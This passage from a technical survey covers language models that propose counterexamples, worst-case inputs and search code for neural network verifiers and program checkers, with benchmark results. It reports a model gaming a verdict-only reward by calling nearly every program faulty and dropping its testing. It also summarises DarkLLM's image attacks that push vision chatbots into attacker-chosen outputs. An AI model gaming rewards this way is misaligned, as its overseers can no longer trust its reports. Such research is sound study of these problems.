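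A box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, over a billion, and the researchers draw it around at most 17 sentences. Almost all of the box is empty. In the two-dimensional example, a solver might report that the classifier fails at (0.2, 0.1). The answer would be correct, and running the classifier on those two numbers would confirm it, but there may be no question a person could type that produces them.

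A proof is more useful here than a counterexample, although a counterexample is normally the easier result to use. If the solver proves the property for the whole box, every sentence that lands in the box gets the right label, even if parts of the box match no sentence. If it finds a violation, the classifier may still be correct on every real sentence in the box. The competition's check does not require a violation to match a sentence either, and it is unknown how many of the 662 violations a user could trigger.

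A proof about a box is useful only if the box contains sentences that someone might type. For the Vicuna experiments, the researchers report that the proved boxes contained 70.6% of the medical variants and 21.7% of the robot variants. These figures are close to the shares of boxes proved, 73.5% and 21.9%, and the same holds for most of the other classifiers. One would expect this if most of the counted variants were the ones the researchers had drawn the boxes around. In that case, the figures give little idea of how many new questions the boxes would contain.

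A program can easily check whether a proof applies to a particular sentence by computing the sentence's vector and comparing its 30 numbers with the limits of each proved box. Casadio and colleagues suggest that a filter could use both the boxes and the classifier. A question in a proved box would go to the rule-based program, and the classifier would catch some of the questions outside the boxes.

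### Rewordings that change the meaning

The solver takes the box as given. If a rewording changes the original's meaning, the box includes a sentence that should get a different label, and the solver cannot detect this.

One sentence in the robot dataset is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rewording no longer asks whether the other party is human, only whether they enjoy conversation. A box around both sentences would make the property require the classifier to treat the second as a question about identity, so an UNSAT answer would prove that the classifier makes this mistake.

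Vicuna made other kinds of errors on the medical questions. It paraphrased "Where did my period go??" literally, as "I seem to have misplaced my period." It paraphrased "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" It also added medical explanations that were not in the original question.

To measure how often a variant no longer deserved the original's label, two people each judged 290 pairs of an original and a variant, including 50 Vicuna rewordings from each dataset. For the robot data, one judge found that 20% of Vicuna's rewordings no longer deserved the label and the other found 24%, compared with 1% and 5% for variants made by simple rules. For the medical data, one judge found 4% of Vicuna's rewordings wrong, while the other found none but was unsure about 26%. The judges often disagreed about which sentences had changed their label, so these are rough estimates.

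Even a modest error rate can affect many boxes. If one in five rewordings is wrong and errors occur independently, about two-thirds of boxes with five rewordings will contain at least one wrong sentence. Errors probably cluster on sentences that are hard to rephrase, which would lower the share of boxes affected.

The researchers tried to remove bad variants automatically by discarding any whose vector had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. This filter removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions but only 8% of its rewordings of medical questions. The resulting boxes were smaller and easier to verify. But the filter depends on the embedding model, so it cannot catch a rewording that the model wrongly places near the original.

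They also counted how many proved boxes contained a sentence from the wrong class. The highest count was 3 on the robot data, where about 740 of the 3,400 boxes were proved, a rate of about 0.4% of proved boxes. There were none on the medical data. One of the wrong-class sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?"

Vicuna may have made more errors than this low rate suggests, because the researchers looked only for variants of sentences that the dataset labels as something else. The sentence about taking pleasure in conversation comes from a question about identity, so they would count it as correct.

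Vicuna is old and small by current standards, and a newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A person could also read a few thousand rewordings before the solver runs. Neither would help with the other sentences in the box, because nobody has written them down.

### What the language model proposes

In this study, Vicuna's rewordings are examples of inputs the classifier should handle. Vicuna was not prompted for the sentence most likely to fool the classifier, or given the classifier's answers so that it could try again. PGD searched for violations during training, and the verifiers searched for them afterwards.

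The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has about 4,200 parameters. The smallest embedding model in the study has 22 million, and Casadio and colleagues left the embedding models out because they considered transformers of this kind too large to verify. If the embedding model places an unusually worded sentence outside every box, the proofs do not apply to it, even if it means the same as a sentence inside one.

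Unlike PGD, however, a language model proposes sentences, so a user could cause any failure they reveal. The study contains some evidence that such failures are common. Before robust training, the classifier missed 9% of the robot questions in the original test set but 28% of those in a reworded version. After robust training, it missed 5% of the reworded ones. These misses count as errors only if the rewording kept the question's meaning. Most of the rewordings came from simple rules rather than Vicuna, and the results do not show which kind the classifier missed more often.

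### The search for a direct test

A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no experiment in which a general language model proposes inputs for a Reluplex-style query. None of the nine closest results had a language model propose inputs to a neural network verifier. The search could easily have missed an experiment that was unpublished or described in other terms.

Several of the results combine a language model with an exact check, but in other fields. In *Neuroforger* (2026), a language model proposes counterexamples to properties of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The system runs each proposal to see whether it violates the property, and sends any that don't back to the model for another attempt. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains a language model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and express them formally.

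*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) instead has a language model propose a loop invariant, a statement that should hold every time a program's loop repeats. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for a case where one of three required conditions fails. If it finds one, the language model uses it to revise the invariant. The language model thus supplies the general claim, much as Vicuna helps to supply the region.

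The safeNLP method would allow a direct test with little new software. A language model would receive a question from the robot dataset and propose rewordings that the classifier might mislabel. A program would compute each rewording's vector, check that it lies in the box and run the classifier. The solver would run only on boxes where every proposal failed. The answers to all 1,080 competition queries are known, and 662 of the boxes contain a violation, so the test could count how many of those 662 contain a violating sentence that the language model can find. The obvious baseline would be rule-based typing errors and word changes, which take almost no compute to generate. A person would still have to read the successful sentences, because the classifier is right to reject a rewording that no longer asks the original question.

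## Worst cases and counterexamples in programs and mathematics

Language models already propose worst-case inputs for computer programs and counterexamples to mathematical statements. An SMT solver, a proof checker or a test run then shows whether each proposal is right. Such experiments measure how good a language model's proposals are, though programs and theorems may be much easier for it to understand than a list of a neural network's weights.

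### The slowest path through a program

Some inputs make a program run far longer than other inputs of the same size, and an attacker can use them to overload a server. In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025) trained WARP, a model with 3 billion parameters, to describe such inputs.

Their main example is QuickSort. It sorts a list by choosing one element as the pivot, moving everything no larger than the pivot to its left, and then sorting the two sides separately. Their version always uses the last element as the pivot. If the list is in ascending order, the last element is the largest, so all the others stay on its left and each round removes only one element. Sorting n numbers then takes n(n - 1)/2 comparisons instead of roughly n log n. A list in descending order needs the same number of comparisons,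 but an ascending list takes slightly longer because every comparison also leads to a swap.

For three numbers, the slowest path therefore has these constraints:

in0 ≤ in2, in1 ≤ in2, in0 ≤ in1

Symbolic execution can find worst-case inputs automatically by running the program on symbols instead of numbers and recording which conditions lead to each path. The number of paths can double with each extra list element, and Koh and colleagues put the number at about a billion for a list of 30 elements. Their tool, SPF-WCA, skips many of these paths but still becomes too slow as the list grows.

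WARP receives the constraints for several small input sizes and must write the constraint for a larger one. For QuickSort, each number must be no larger than any later one. With 30 numbers this gives 435 inequalities, but a chain of 29 is equivalent, so the researchers check for logical equivalence instead of comparing text. Z3 looks for values that satisfy the prediction but not the known answer, and then for values that satisfy the known answer but not the prediction. If both queries return UNSAT, the prediction is correct.

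The same test supplies the training reward. A prediction earns 0.9 if Z3 proves it equivalent to the known answer, and another 0.1 if it has the right format. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the average of the 16. Most of the training programs are artificial. One, for example, runs a slow loop only if each number in a list is the sum of the two before it.

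The test set has 671 problems from 20 Java programs (the published list names 19), including sorting, searching and route-finding. Koh and colleagues report these average accuracies over three trials:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 9.8 |
| WARP | 3 billion | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 23.2 |
| Falcon3-10B | 10 billion | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 35.8 |
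| GPT-4.1 | not published | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 50.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | not published | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 69.9 |
| o4-mini | not published | 88.4 |

Training with the solver's feedback roughly quadrupled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, the model WARP started from. But o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored more than twice as high as WARP without this training.

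Some of the problems are easy. In the researchers' sample problem, the constraints for sizes 7, 10, 12 and 13 are identical, so a model could probably get size 14 right by copying them. Long extrapolations are rare. In 666 of the 671 problems, the target is at most 15 larger than the largest example, and no target is above 30.

The researchers set this limit because the Z3 check requires a known answer for comparison. Predictions would be most useful at sizes that symbolic execution cannot reach, but this check is impossible there because no answer is known. A weaker check would still work, in which Z3 finds an input that satisfies the predicted constraint and the program is timed on it. This could confirm that the input is slow, but not that it is the slowest, because a solver would have to consider every path to rule out a slower one.

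The equivalence test is also stricter than an attacker or a tester needs. If WARP predicted in0 < in1 < in2 for QuickSort, every list that satisfied the prediction would be a worst case. But the prediction would receive only the 0.1 for format, because it leaves out worst cases with equal numbers.

Length is another obstacle, since the longest correct answer in the test set has 14,476 tokens and WARP can write about 8,000. Koh and colleagues are therefore trying to have the model write a short Python program that prints the constraint. In early tests, this raised the accuracy of an old version of GPT-4 to over 90%.

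### Inputs that break faulty programs

Finding an input that makes a program give a wrong answer is closer to finding a counterexample for a network. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called REFUTE. It contains 324 faulty programs submitted to contests on the website Codeforces, chosen after the researchers removed 58 that random inputs could break and 21 that contained deliberate traps. The language model sees the problem and the faulty program, and writes a script that prints an input. The researchers then run the faulty program and a correct one on this input and compare the outputs.

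The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for just under 9% of the programs. The researchers estimated from its contest rating that it could solve almost half of the problems itself. Letting the models run code raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 5.8% to 8.6% but did not help o3-mini.

A reliable check helped more. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write a generator of random inputs and a slow but simple solution, and then searched for inputs on which this solution and the faulty program disagreed. This broke only 4.0% of the programs, partly because the model's own solutions were often wrong. Replacing the model's solution with the official one raised the rate to 15.1%. Showing the model the official solution without running such a search broke only 3.7%. A model proposing inputs for a neural network would always have a reliable check, because the network itself serves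 as one.

Models have improved greatly since then. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 2,125 faulty programs from other contests. Without running any code, Claude Opus 4.8 found inputs that broke 76% of them, and the best model broke 82%. The set includes 1,046 programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests until another user found an input that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of these, while the two best models in REFUTE broke about 4% of the similar programs there. The problems differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

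Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of tools and training. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters broke 16% of the programs without tools and 41% when it could run code. After reinforcement learning with a checker, it broke 63%. The training reward was at most 1 point, of which 0.75 was for an input that broke the program. Correctly calling a program faulty without giving a working input earned only 0.05.

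The researchers chose this reward because an earlier version, which rewarded only the verdict, had failed. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could score well by calling nearly everything faulty. The model almost stopped testing programs, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one.

A failed search was still weak evidence that a program was correct. In one training run, the researchers tested the model on difficult problems where a third of the programs were correct. About 78% of the programs it accepted were correct, and the rest had faults it had missed. The trained model also found inputs that broke two programs that had passed the official tests.

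### False mathematical statements

A counterexample can also disprove a mathematical statement. *Learning to Disprove* creates candidate false statements by removing a condition from a true theorem. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime. Without the condition "greater than 2", the statement is false, and 2 is a counterexample. The method turned 321,929 theorems into 575,039 candidates. Some of these may still be true, because the removed condition may have been unnecessary.

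One language model proposes a counterexample, and another writes a proof in Lean that it works. Lean is a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. On hard problems every attempt may fail, which leaves nothing to learn from, so the method also gives partial credit. A counterexample always violates the condition that was removed from the original theorem, since otherwise the theorem would apply to it. In the example, this means the counterexample cannot be greater than 2. Proving that the proposed counterexample violates the condition is worth 0.2 points, and proving that it is a counterexample is worth 0.8. Models trained with partial credit solved about 49% of the validation problems on the first attempt, compared with 43% for models trained without it.

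The researchers also tested the models on 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples. On the first attempt, the trained pair solved 222, the best existing theorem-proving model solved 127, and the general model DeepSeek-R1 solved 61. With nine attempts per problem, the numbers rose to 302, 224 and 158.

Most of the gain came from writing better proofs, not from proposing better counterexamples. The researchers replaced each trained model with its original version to separate the two effects. These are the percentages solved on the first attempt:

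| Models with training | Validation problems | Textbook problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.2 | 14.1 |
| Proposer only | 30.9 | 15.2 |
| Proof writer only | 47.2 | 19.1 |
| Both | 49.8 | 20.9 |

Only the proposer's small gain is relevant to neural network verification, because a violating input needs no written proof. But the experiment may understate what a proposer can learn, because the proof writer sometimes used its own counterexample instead of the proposed one, so the proposer could get credit for an example it had not suggested.

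In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) check counterexamples with programs instead of written proofs. They collected 4,707 false statements from algebra and real analysis, each with its own short Python program that tests whether a proposed counterexample meets every remaining condition and violates the conclusion. A typical check takes about 0.13 seconds.

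They first trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate correct counterexamples, and then used reinforcement learning with the checkers. The original model succeeded on the first attempt for 30% of 201 test statements. Imitation raised this to 35%, a gain within the margin of error, and reinforcement learning raised it to 50%. Six commercial models from Google and DeepSeek scored between 42% and 58%.

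Imitation also taught the model to offer a counterexample to anything, because every training statement was false. When the researchers gave it 347 true theorems in the same format, it did not identify any of them as true. One theorem gives conditions under which a sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit. The model offered the functions x^n on [0, 1], whose limit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. These functions are a standard example of a discontinuous limit, but they do not meet the theorem's conditions.

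How much reinforcement learning reduced this problem depended on the reward. With partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, the model recognised 34% of the true theorems. When it was rewarded only for making the conclusion fail, it recognised 65% and did just as well on false statements as it had with partial credit. Partial credit gave a wrong counterexample a higher reward than the answer that none exists. Without partial credit, neither answer was rewarded, so training encouraged guessing less.

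It is unclear whether the repaired model was better than the original at recognising true theorems. The original scored only 27%, mostly because it ran out of space before giving a clear answer. Under more lenient scoring, the original reached 86% and the best repaired version 69%. The imitation-trained model scored zero under both scoring methods.

If a checker tests every suggestion, a language model that never stops making them only wastes time. This fault would matter more if someone used the model's answer to decide which queries should get a full proof.

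The checkers in this study are also less reliable than Lean. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote them, and some use shortcuts that would not work for every input. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of their decisions and agreed with 173. Of the 101 counterexamples the checkers had accepted, two were invalid.

### Repairing a proposal after a failed check

When a proposal fails, a solver can give a specific reason, which a language model can use to try again. Several systems do this for loop invariants. An invariant has to hold when the loop starts, each iteration has to preserve it, and it has to imply the desired result when the loop ends.

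*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with a = 0 and repeats a loop m times, each time adding or subtracting 1. A counter j starts at 1 and increases by 1 with each repetition. The aim is to prove that a ends up between -m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a always lies between -(j - 1) and j - 1, and that j is at least 1. These facts were not enough for the proof, because the loop ending implies only that j is greater than m. The solver could not rule out a much larger j, which would allow a to fall outside the range.

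The researchers' system, LORIS, has the model explain why its invariant should be sufficient, and a language model then translates the explanation into logical formulas. In one step, the model inferred j = m + 1 from j > m, which is invalid because m = 1 and j = 3 satisfy j > m but not j = m + 1. An SMT solver detected the error, and LORIS reported the faulty step to the model. The model then added the missing condition, j ≤ m + 1, and the proof succeeded. When the researchers had told the model only that its invariant was insufficient, it had replaced a correct part with a wrong one. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in the main test.

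The system in *Loop Invariant Generation* gives Z3's counterexample directly to the model and reportedly solved all 133 programs in its test. OpenAI's o1 needed no repairs, while o1-mini needed them on 5 programs and o3-mini on 38. One of the repaired invariants gives reason to doubt the perfect score. It requires the variable "size" to be at least 0, so it fails at the start of the loop if "size" is negative, unless the program rules out negative values.

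The published query also contains an error. It searches for values that violate all three conditions at once, which is impossible because one violation requires the invariant to be false and another requires it to be true. Z3 would therefore return UNSAT for any invariant, even a wrong one. The system did receive counterexamples from Z3, so its software must have used a different query. Still, a wrong proposal can pass a correct solver's check if the formula is wrong.

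Unlike a failed input, a good loop invariant shortens a proof, because it replaces an unlimited number of repetitions with three checks. Feed-forward networks have no loops, but a statement about a hidden layer could play a similar role. A solver could prove that every input in a region produces hidden values within certain limits, and then that all hidden values within those limits lead to an acceptable output. Together, the two proofs would establish the property, and each would cover only part of the network. A language model could propose the limits, but choosing good ones would require some knowledge of what the hidden values do.

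### Readable programs and unreadable weights

A language model can often infer a bad case from a program's text. In QuickSort, the line that chooses the last element as the pivot is enough to suggest an ordered list as a bad case. The model's training data may also include a textbook description of this weakness.

*Neuroforger* gives the example of a short program that works like a bank on a blockchain. The property that a withdrawal leaves every other customer's balance unchanged is false for this program. The withdrawal code itself changes only one balance, but the payment can trigger the recipient's code, which can have the money deposited again under another customer's name. GPT-5 wrote a program that does this, and a test run confirmed the violation. The Certora Prover, a verification tool that relies on SMT solvers, had wrongly reported the property as true.

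In the full test, GPT-5 found violations of 48 of the 52 false properties. It produced no false alarms on the 57 true ones, since the system accepts only violations that a test run confirms. All the properties were about versions of the same short program, so the results may not carry over to larger programs.

A trained network is much harder to understand by reading than a program is, because its weights are listed with no explanation of what each unit does, as with the ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. WARP also relied on a pattern that stays the same as the input grows. The worst-case rule for QuickSort is the same for 4 numbers as for 30, but two networks trained for the same task may have different violations.

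Hand-built networks, such as those in the SAT ReLU benchmark, are an exception, because a language model might be able to recover the logic formulas from their weights and solve them.

For other networks, the task may be easier to understand than the weights. The ACAS Xu networks approximate a table of advice, so they may be more likely to make mistakes where the advice changes abruptly. A language model could suggest encounters near these changes, such as one with an intruder that is almost far enough away to ignore. No one appears to have tested whether such suggestions would be better than random inputs at exposing mistakes.

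### Models that run the search themselves

A language model may not need to understand the weights if it can run code. Given the network's file and the property, it could write a gradient search, run it, look at the best outputs and try again with different settings. The experiments on faulty programs suggest that running code would help. In tests by Deng and colleagues, it raised the Qwen model's success rate and also raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, from 31% to 58%.

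For neural networks, though, the gradient search would find most of the worst cases, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already run such a search automatically. The language model could contribute only through its changes to the search, such as different starting points or a different quantity to maximise. An experiment to measure this contribution would have to give the verifier's standard search as much computing time as the modified search, including the time the language model spends writing.

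## Language models that write or steer the search software

A language model can also write the search code or advise a solver on where to search next, instead of proposing an input for each query. If it writes the code, the model has to run only once, and the finished program can then handle thousands of queries at its own speed.

### Vibecheck

The most developed example is Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means a language model writes the software from plain-language instructions and people read little of the code.

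Most of Vibecheck's methods already existed. According to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it combines bound propagation, adjustable lines like those in α,β-CROWN, and a fast, possibly new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It can also use mixed-integer programming, which represents the state of each ReLU as a variable that must be 0 or 1.

Two further methods, zonotopes and star sets, keep track of how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons have the values x and -x, for x in [-1, 1]. Tracking each neuron's range separately allows their sum to be anything from -2 to 2. A zonotope expresses both values in terms of the same unknown, which cancels out and leaves a sum of 0. A star set does the same but can also include linear constraints on the unknowns, such as the condition that a certain ReLU is active.

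Vibecheck's score was 97% of α,β-CROWN's in the regular track and 96% in the extended track. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, a verifier that Bak first published in 2021. It came 11th, with 58 wrong or unsupported answers. But nnenum ran without a graphics processor and competed in only about half the benchmarks, so comparing it with Vibecheck does not show how much the language model contributed.

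### Trust in model-written proofs

The organisers' table of incorrect results lists 8 of the 13 tools, but not Vibecheck. The organisers ran the network on each of the 1,161 violating inputs that Vibecheck found, so for those results it doesn't matter who wrote the code.

The 1,947 proofs are harder to judge. A false proof can be detected only if the property is false, Vibecheck misses the violation and another tool finds it. α,β-CROWN found 21 more violations than Vibecheck, so there were probably at least 20 such queries. Vibecheck reported no proof for any of them, which is a good sign, but the sample is small and Vibecheck may have run out of time on some of them.

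Agreement with other tools is further evidence that a verifier's proofs are correct, but only if the tools are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN, for example, proved the same 418 safeNLP properties. However, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT once gave the same false proofs because both used a library that had a bug. A language model that has learned from public verification code could reproduce such a bug without using the library.

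Tests that the language model writes for its own code have a similar weakness. If the model makes a mistake about how a layer works, both the code and the test may contain it. Tests whose answers come from another source, such as networks with planted counterexamples, avoid this problem. Vibecheck had no penalties on the competition's benchmark of such networks.

Human-written code can also be wrong, as the bug in the shared library shows. It would be safer to require a proof for every UNSAT answer and verify it with a separate program, such as the certified checker that Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built for Marabou. A language model could then rewrite the search code freely, because the checker would reject the proof if an error in that code led to a false UNSAT answer. The description of Vibecheck mentions no such proofs.

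### GANRA

In *Using GPUs and LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems*, Brix, Walczak and colleagues (2026) had a language model write part of GANRA, an SMT solver for formulas that contain polynomials, such as x² + y² = 1. GANRA uses gradient descent instead of complete methods, whose running time grows doubly exponentially in the worst case.

One of the researchers' examples asks for two points on a circle of radius 1 that are at least 1 apart. If the points are (a, b) and (c, d), GANRA tries to bring this sum down to zero:

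max(|a² + b² - 1| - ε, 0) + max(|c² + d² - 1| - ε, 0) + max(1 - (a - c)² - (b - d)², 0)

Each term measures how far one of the three conditions is from being true. The tolerance ε, usually 0.0001, gives gradient descent a slightly wider target than the circle.

Because of this tolerance, the sum can be zero at a point that is not a solution. For example, it is zero for (1, 0) and (0, -0.99996), although the second point lies just inside the circle. GANRA therefore passes the formula to the solver Z3, with each variable restricted to a small range around the candidate. Here, these ranges contain an exact solution, (1, 0) and (0, -1). If Z3 confirms that a solution exists, the formula is satisfiable. If Z3 finds none or runs out of time, GANRA starts again from new random points. A formula with only inequalities doesn't need Z3, because GANRA can test the candidate's values directly.

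In another set of problems, from biology, the task is to determine whether a polynomial can equal exactly zero. Gradient descent can easily overshoot zero, so GANRA instead looks for one point where the polynomial is negative and another where it is positive. Since polynomials are continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between them. For instance, x³ - 2 is -1 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2, so it is zero for some x between 1 and 2. This proves that a solution exists without finding its exact value.

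The language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote the code that evaluates the formulas on a graphics processor. These processors are fastest when they perform many similar operations at once, so the model had to find operations it could group together. The researchers gave it two example problems for each benchmark and copied its code into GANRA without editing it. One version had a syntax error, which the model fixed when they sent it the error message. The code was also somewhat wasteful, for instance calculating the distance between each pair of points twice on the sphere problems.

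A mistake in the model's code cannot lead to a wrong SAT answer as long as the final check uses the original formula and does not rely on that code. If the code evaluates the wrong formula, its candidates fail the check and the solver eventually times out.

The researchers tested GANRA on 45 "Kissing" problems, which generalise the circle example to more points and dimensions, and 120 of the biology problems, called Sturm-MBO. Each had a limit of 10 minutes:

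| Solver | Kissing: solved | Kissing: average seconds | Sturm-MBO: solved | Sturm-MBO: average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 34 | 38.0 | 1 | not compared |
| CVC5 | 16 | not compared | 0 | not compared |
| ugotNL | 27 | not compared | 10 | 139.1 |
| NRAgo | 39 | 24.7 | 6 | not compared |
| GANRA, no grouping | 39 | 30.5 | 10 | 333.6 |
| GANRA, code by o1-preview | 40 | 9.6 | 38 | 35.9 |
| GANRA, code optimised by hand | 40 | 9.1 | 57 | 14.9 |

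The averages cover only problems that all the compared solvers solved. On Kissing, the language model's code was about as good as the researchers' own. On Sturm-MBO, it solved 28 more problems than the version without grouping, but 19 fewer than the hand-optimised version. The other solvers worked on the original Sturm-MBO problems, while GANRA searched for a sign change. This difference probably does not explain GANRA's lead, because the other solvers did no better when they did the same.

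GANRA cannot prove that a formula has no solution. It always times out on unsatisfiable problems, and the timeout looks the same as one on a difficult satisfiable problem. Brix and colleagues therefore recommend running it alongside a complete solver.

This method would help little with ordinary neural network queries, because standard software already runs networks efficiently on graphics processors and PGD already searches from many starting points at once. A method like GANRA's might be more useful for properties that combine a network with other nonlinear formulas, which the competition's new file format allows.

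### Attacks on image classifiers

Language models have also helped to attack image classifiers, though without a solver. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model to steer a separate program that makes small changes to images. The user describes the aim of the attack in words. The altered images led six chatbots that describe images to give the attacker's intended description in 50 to 68% of cases. An earlier method that also avoids a new search for each image succeeded in 44 to 60% of cases, while one that optimises every image separately succeeded in 63 to 89%. The language model therefore makes attacks more convenient to specify, but a separate search for each image still works better.

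Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models can write attacks that break published defences against adversarial inputs. In the first version of the study, one agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results:

| Agent | Exercises broken (%) | Real defences broken (%) |
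|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. The gap between the columns suggests that untidy research code is a large part of the difficulty. Networks in the verification competition all come in one standard format, so working with them might be more like the exercises for an agent.

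### Why a bad split cannot cause a wrong answer

A language model could also suggest which ReLU a solver should split on next during a proof. If the solver is sound, a bad suggestion cannot make its answer wrong. Splitting on a ReLU with input z gives one case with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0, and every network input falls into at least one of them, whichever ReLU is split. If the solver rules out a violation in both cases, there is none. If it finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the network.

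Bad advice can waste a lot of time, however. A network has a finite number of ReLUs, so the solver will finish eventually, but it may have to check far more cases than necessary. If there is a time limit, the solver may reach it before completing a proof that it would otherwise have finished in time.

The argument also assumes that the solver handles each case correctly. In the tests with planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN's bug caused more false proofs when the tool split on neurons than when it split on inputs, although the choice of split did not cause the bug itself.

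### Trying out splits in advance

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it can help to choose better ReLUs to split. The method selects a few promising ReLUs, tries a split on each, propagates the bounds, and splits once more in each case. It then undoes all of these steps and splits on the ReLU that gave the best result.

In Marabou, the score depends on how many other ReLUs each case forces into one state. If one case settles p of them and the other settles q, the score is

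pq / (p + q + 1)

A split that settles 5 in each of its two cases scores 25/11, or about 2.3. One that settles 9 in the first case and 1 in the second scores only 9/11, or about 0.8, because it leaves the second case almost as hard as the original problem.

Trying 10 ReLUs in this way takes about 60 rounds of bound propagation for a single choice. The method is therefore used only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects the most later work. Two queries show the cost and the benefit:

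| Query | Usual method | With lookahead | Time spent on lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.22 s | 2.48 s | 2.17 s |
| Hard | 537.62 s | 66.14 s | 7.01 s |

On the hard query, seven seconds of lookahead saved nearly eight minutes. On the easy one, lookahead made the solver 11 times slower.

The average benefit was much smaller. On one benchmark, lookahead raised the number of queries Marabou solved by 57%, from 30 to 47, but with other settings Marabou solved as few as 36. Across all 2,355 queries, the total rose by 3%, from 1,192 to 1,228. In α,β-CROWN, which already tries splits one level deep, lookahead increased the number of solved queries by only two out of 1,072, but it made the proofs that needed branch and bound 15 to 24% faster on average.

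### Learning from a false alarm

A failed proof can also show where to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the point in the region where the solver's lower bound on the correct label's lead is smallest. For example, if the bound is 2x - 3y + 1, with x and y between 0 and 1, it is smallest at x = 0 and y = 1, where it equals -2. The method then runs the real network on that input. If the network gives the wrong label, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, it is a false alarm, and the bound is too loose there.

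The method then looks for the ReLUs responsible for the false alarm. For example, ReLU A has an input range of [-2, 18] and ReLU B has a range of [-4, 4]. At the false alarm, their inputs are 8 and 0. The straight line that bounds A from above gives 9 when the true output is 8, an error of 1. The line for B gives 2 when the true output is 0, an error of 2. B has the larger error at this point, although a rule that splits the widest range would choose A. The method multiplies each error by how strongly the ReLU affects the bound, and splits the ReLU with the largest product. It counts only errors in the upper line, since α,β-CROWN can already improve the lower line by adjusting its slope.

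The researchers compared this method with BaBSR, a fast standard rule, and with FSB, the rule in α,β-CROWN that tries out splits:

| Network | Average branches: BaBSR | New method | FSB | Average seconds: BaBSR | New method | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
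| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

On the Deep network, the new method needed about 200 times fewer branches than BaBSR but saved only 28% of the time, so most of the time must have gone into other steps. A few difficult queries also dominate the averages. On the Wide network, the new method was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries, although its average was worse.

A small change to the rule had a much larger effect. When the researchers measured each ReLU's influence with the real network's gradient instead of the solver's bounds, the average number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to 310,939, and the time rose from 7 seconds to 212. Both measures sound reasonable, so a language model could easily suggest the wrong one.

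An input that a language model proposes could also show where the bounds are loose, but it would have to be a better guide than the false alarm to be worth using. The false alarm takes almost no extra computation to obtain and comes from the bound that needs to improve. Using the centre of the region instead of the false alarm raised the average number of branches on the Wide network from 52,884 to 79,847.

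### What advice from a language model would cost

Neither study used a language model, but their running times show how fast one would have to be. On the Base network, α,β-CROWN with the new method processed more than 1,600 branches per second. If a language model took five seconds to respond, the verifier could process more than 8,000 branches in that time. Using the model to guide every split would therefore be too slow, though it might be practical for the first few.

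Even then, advice from a language model would be worthwhile only on hard queries. The solver could run without it for a minute and call the model only if the query was still unsolved. On Marabou's hard query, 30 seconds of advice would have saved many times that much time if it had been as good as lookahead. But lookahead measures the effect of each split directly, while a language model would have to predict it from a long list of weights and bounds. There is little reason to expect its predictions to be better than those of a simple formula.

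A language model could suggest ten ReLUs, and lookahead could choose among them. Davis and colleagues say a learned rule could make this first selection, though they note that such rules usually need training in advance and depend on the networks they were trained on.

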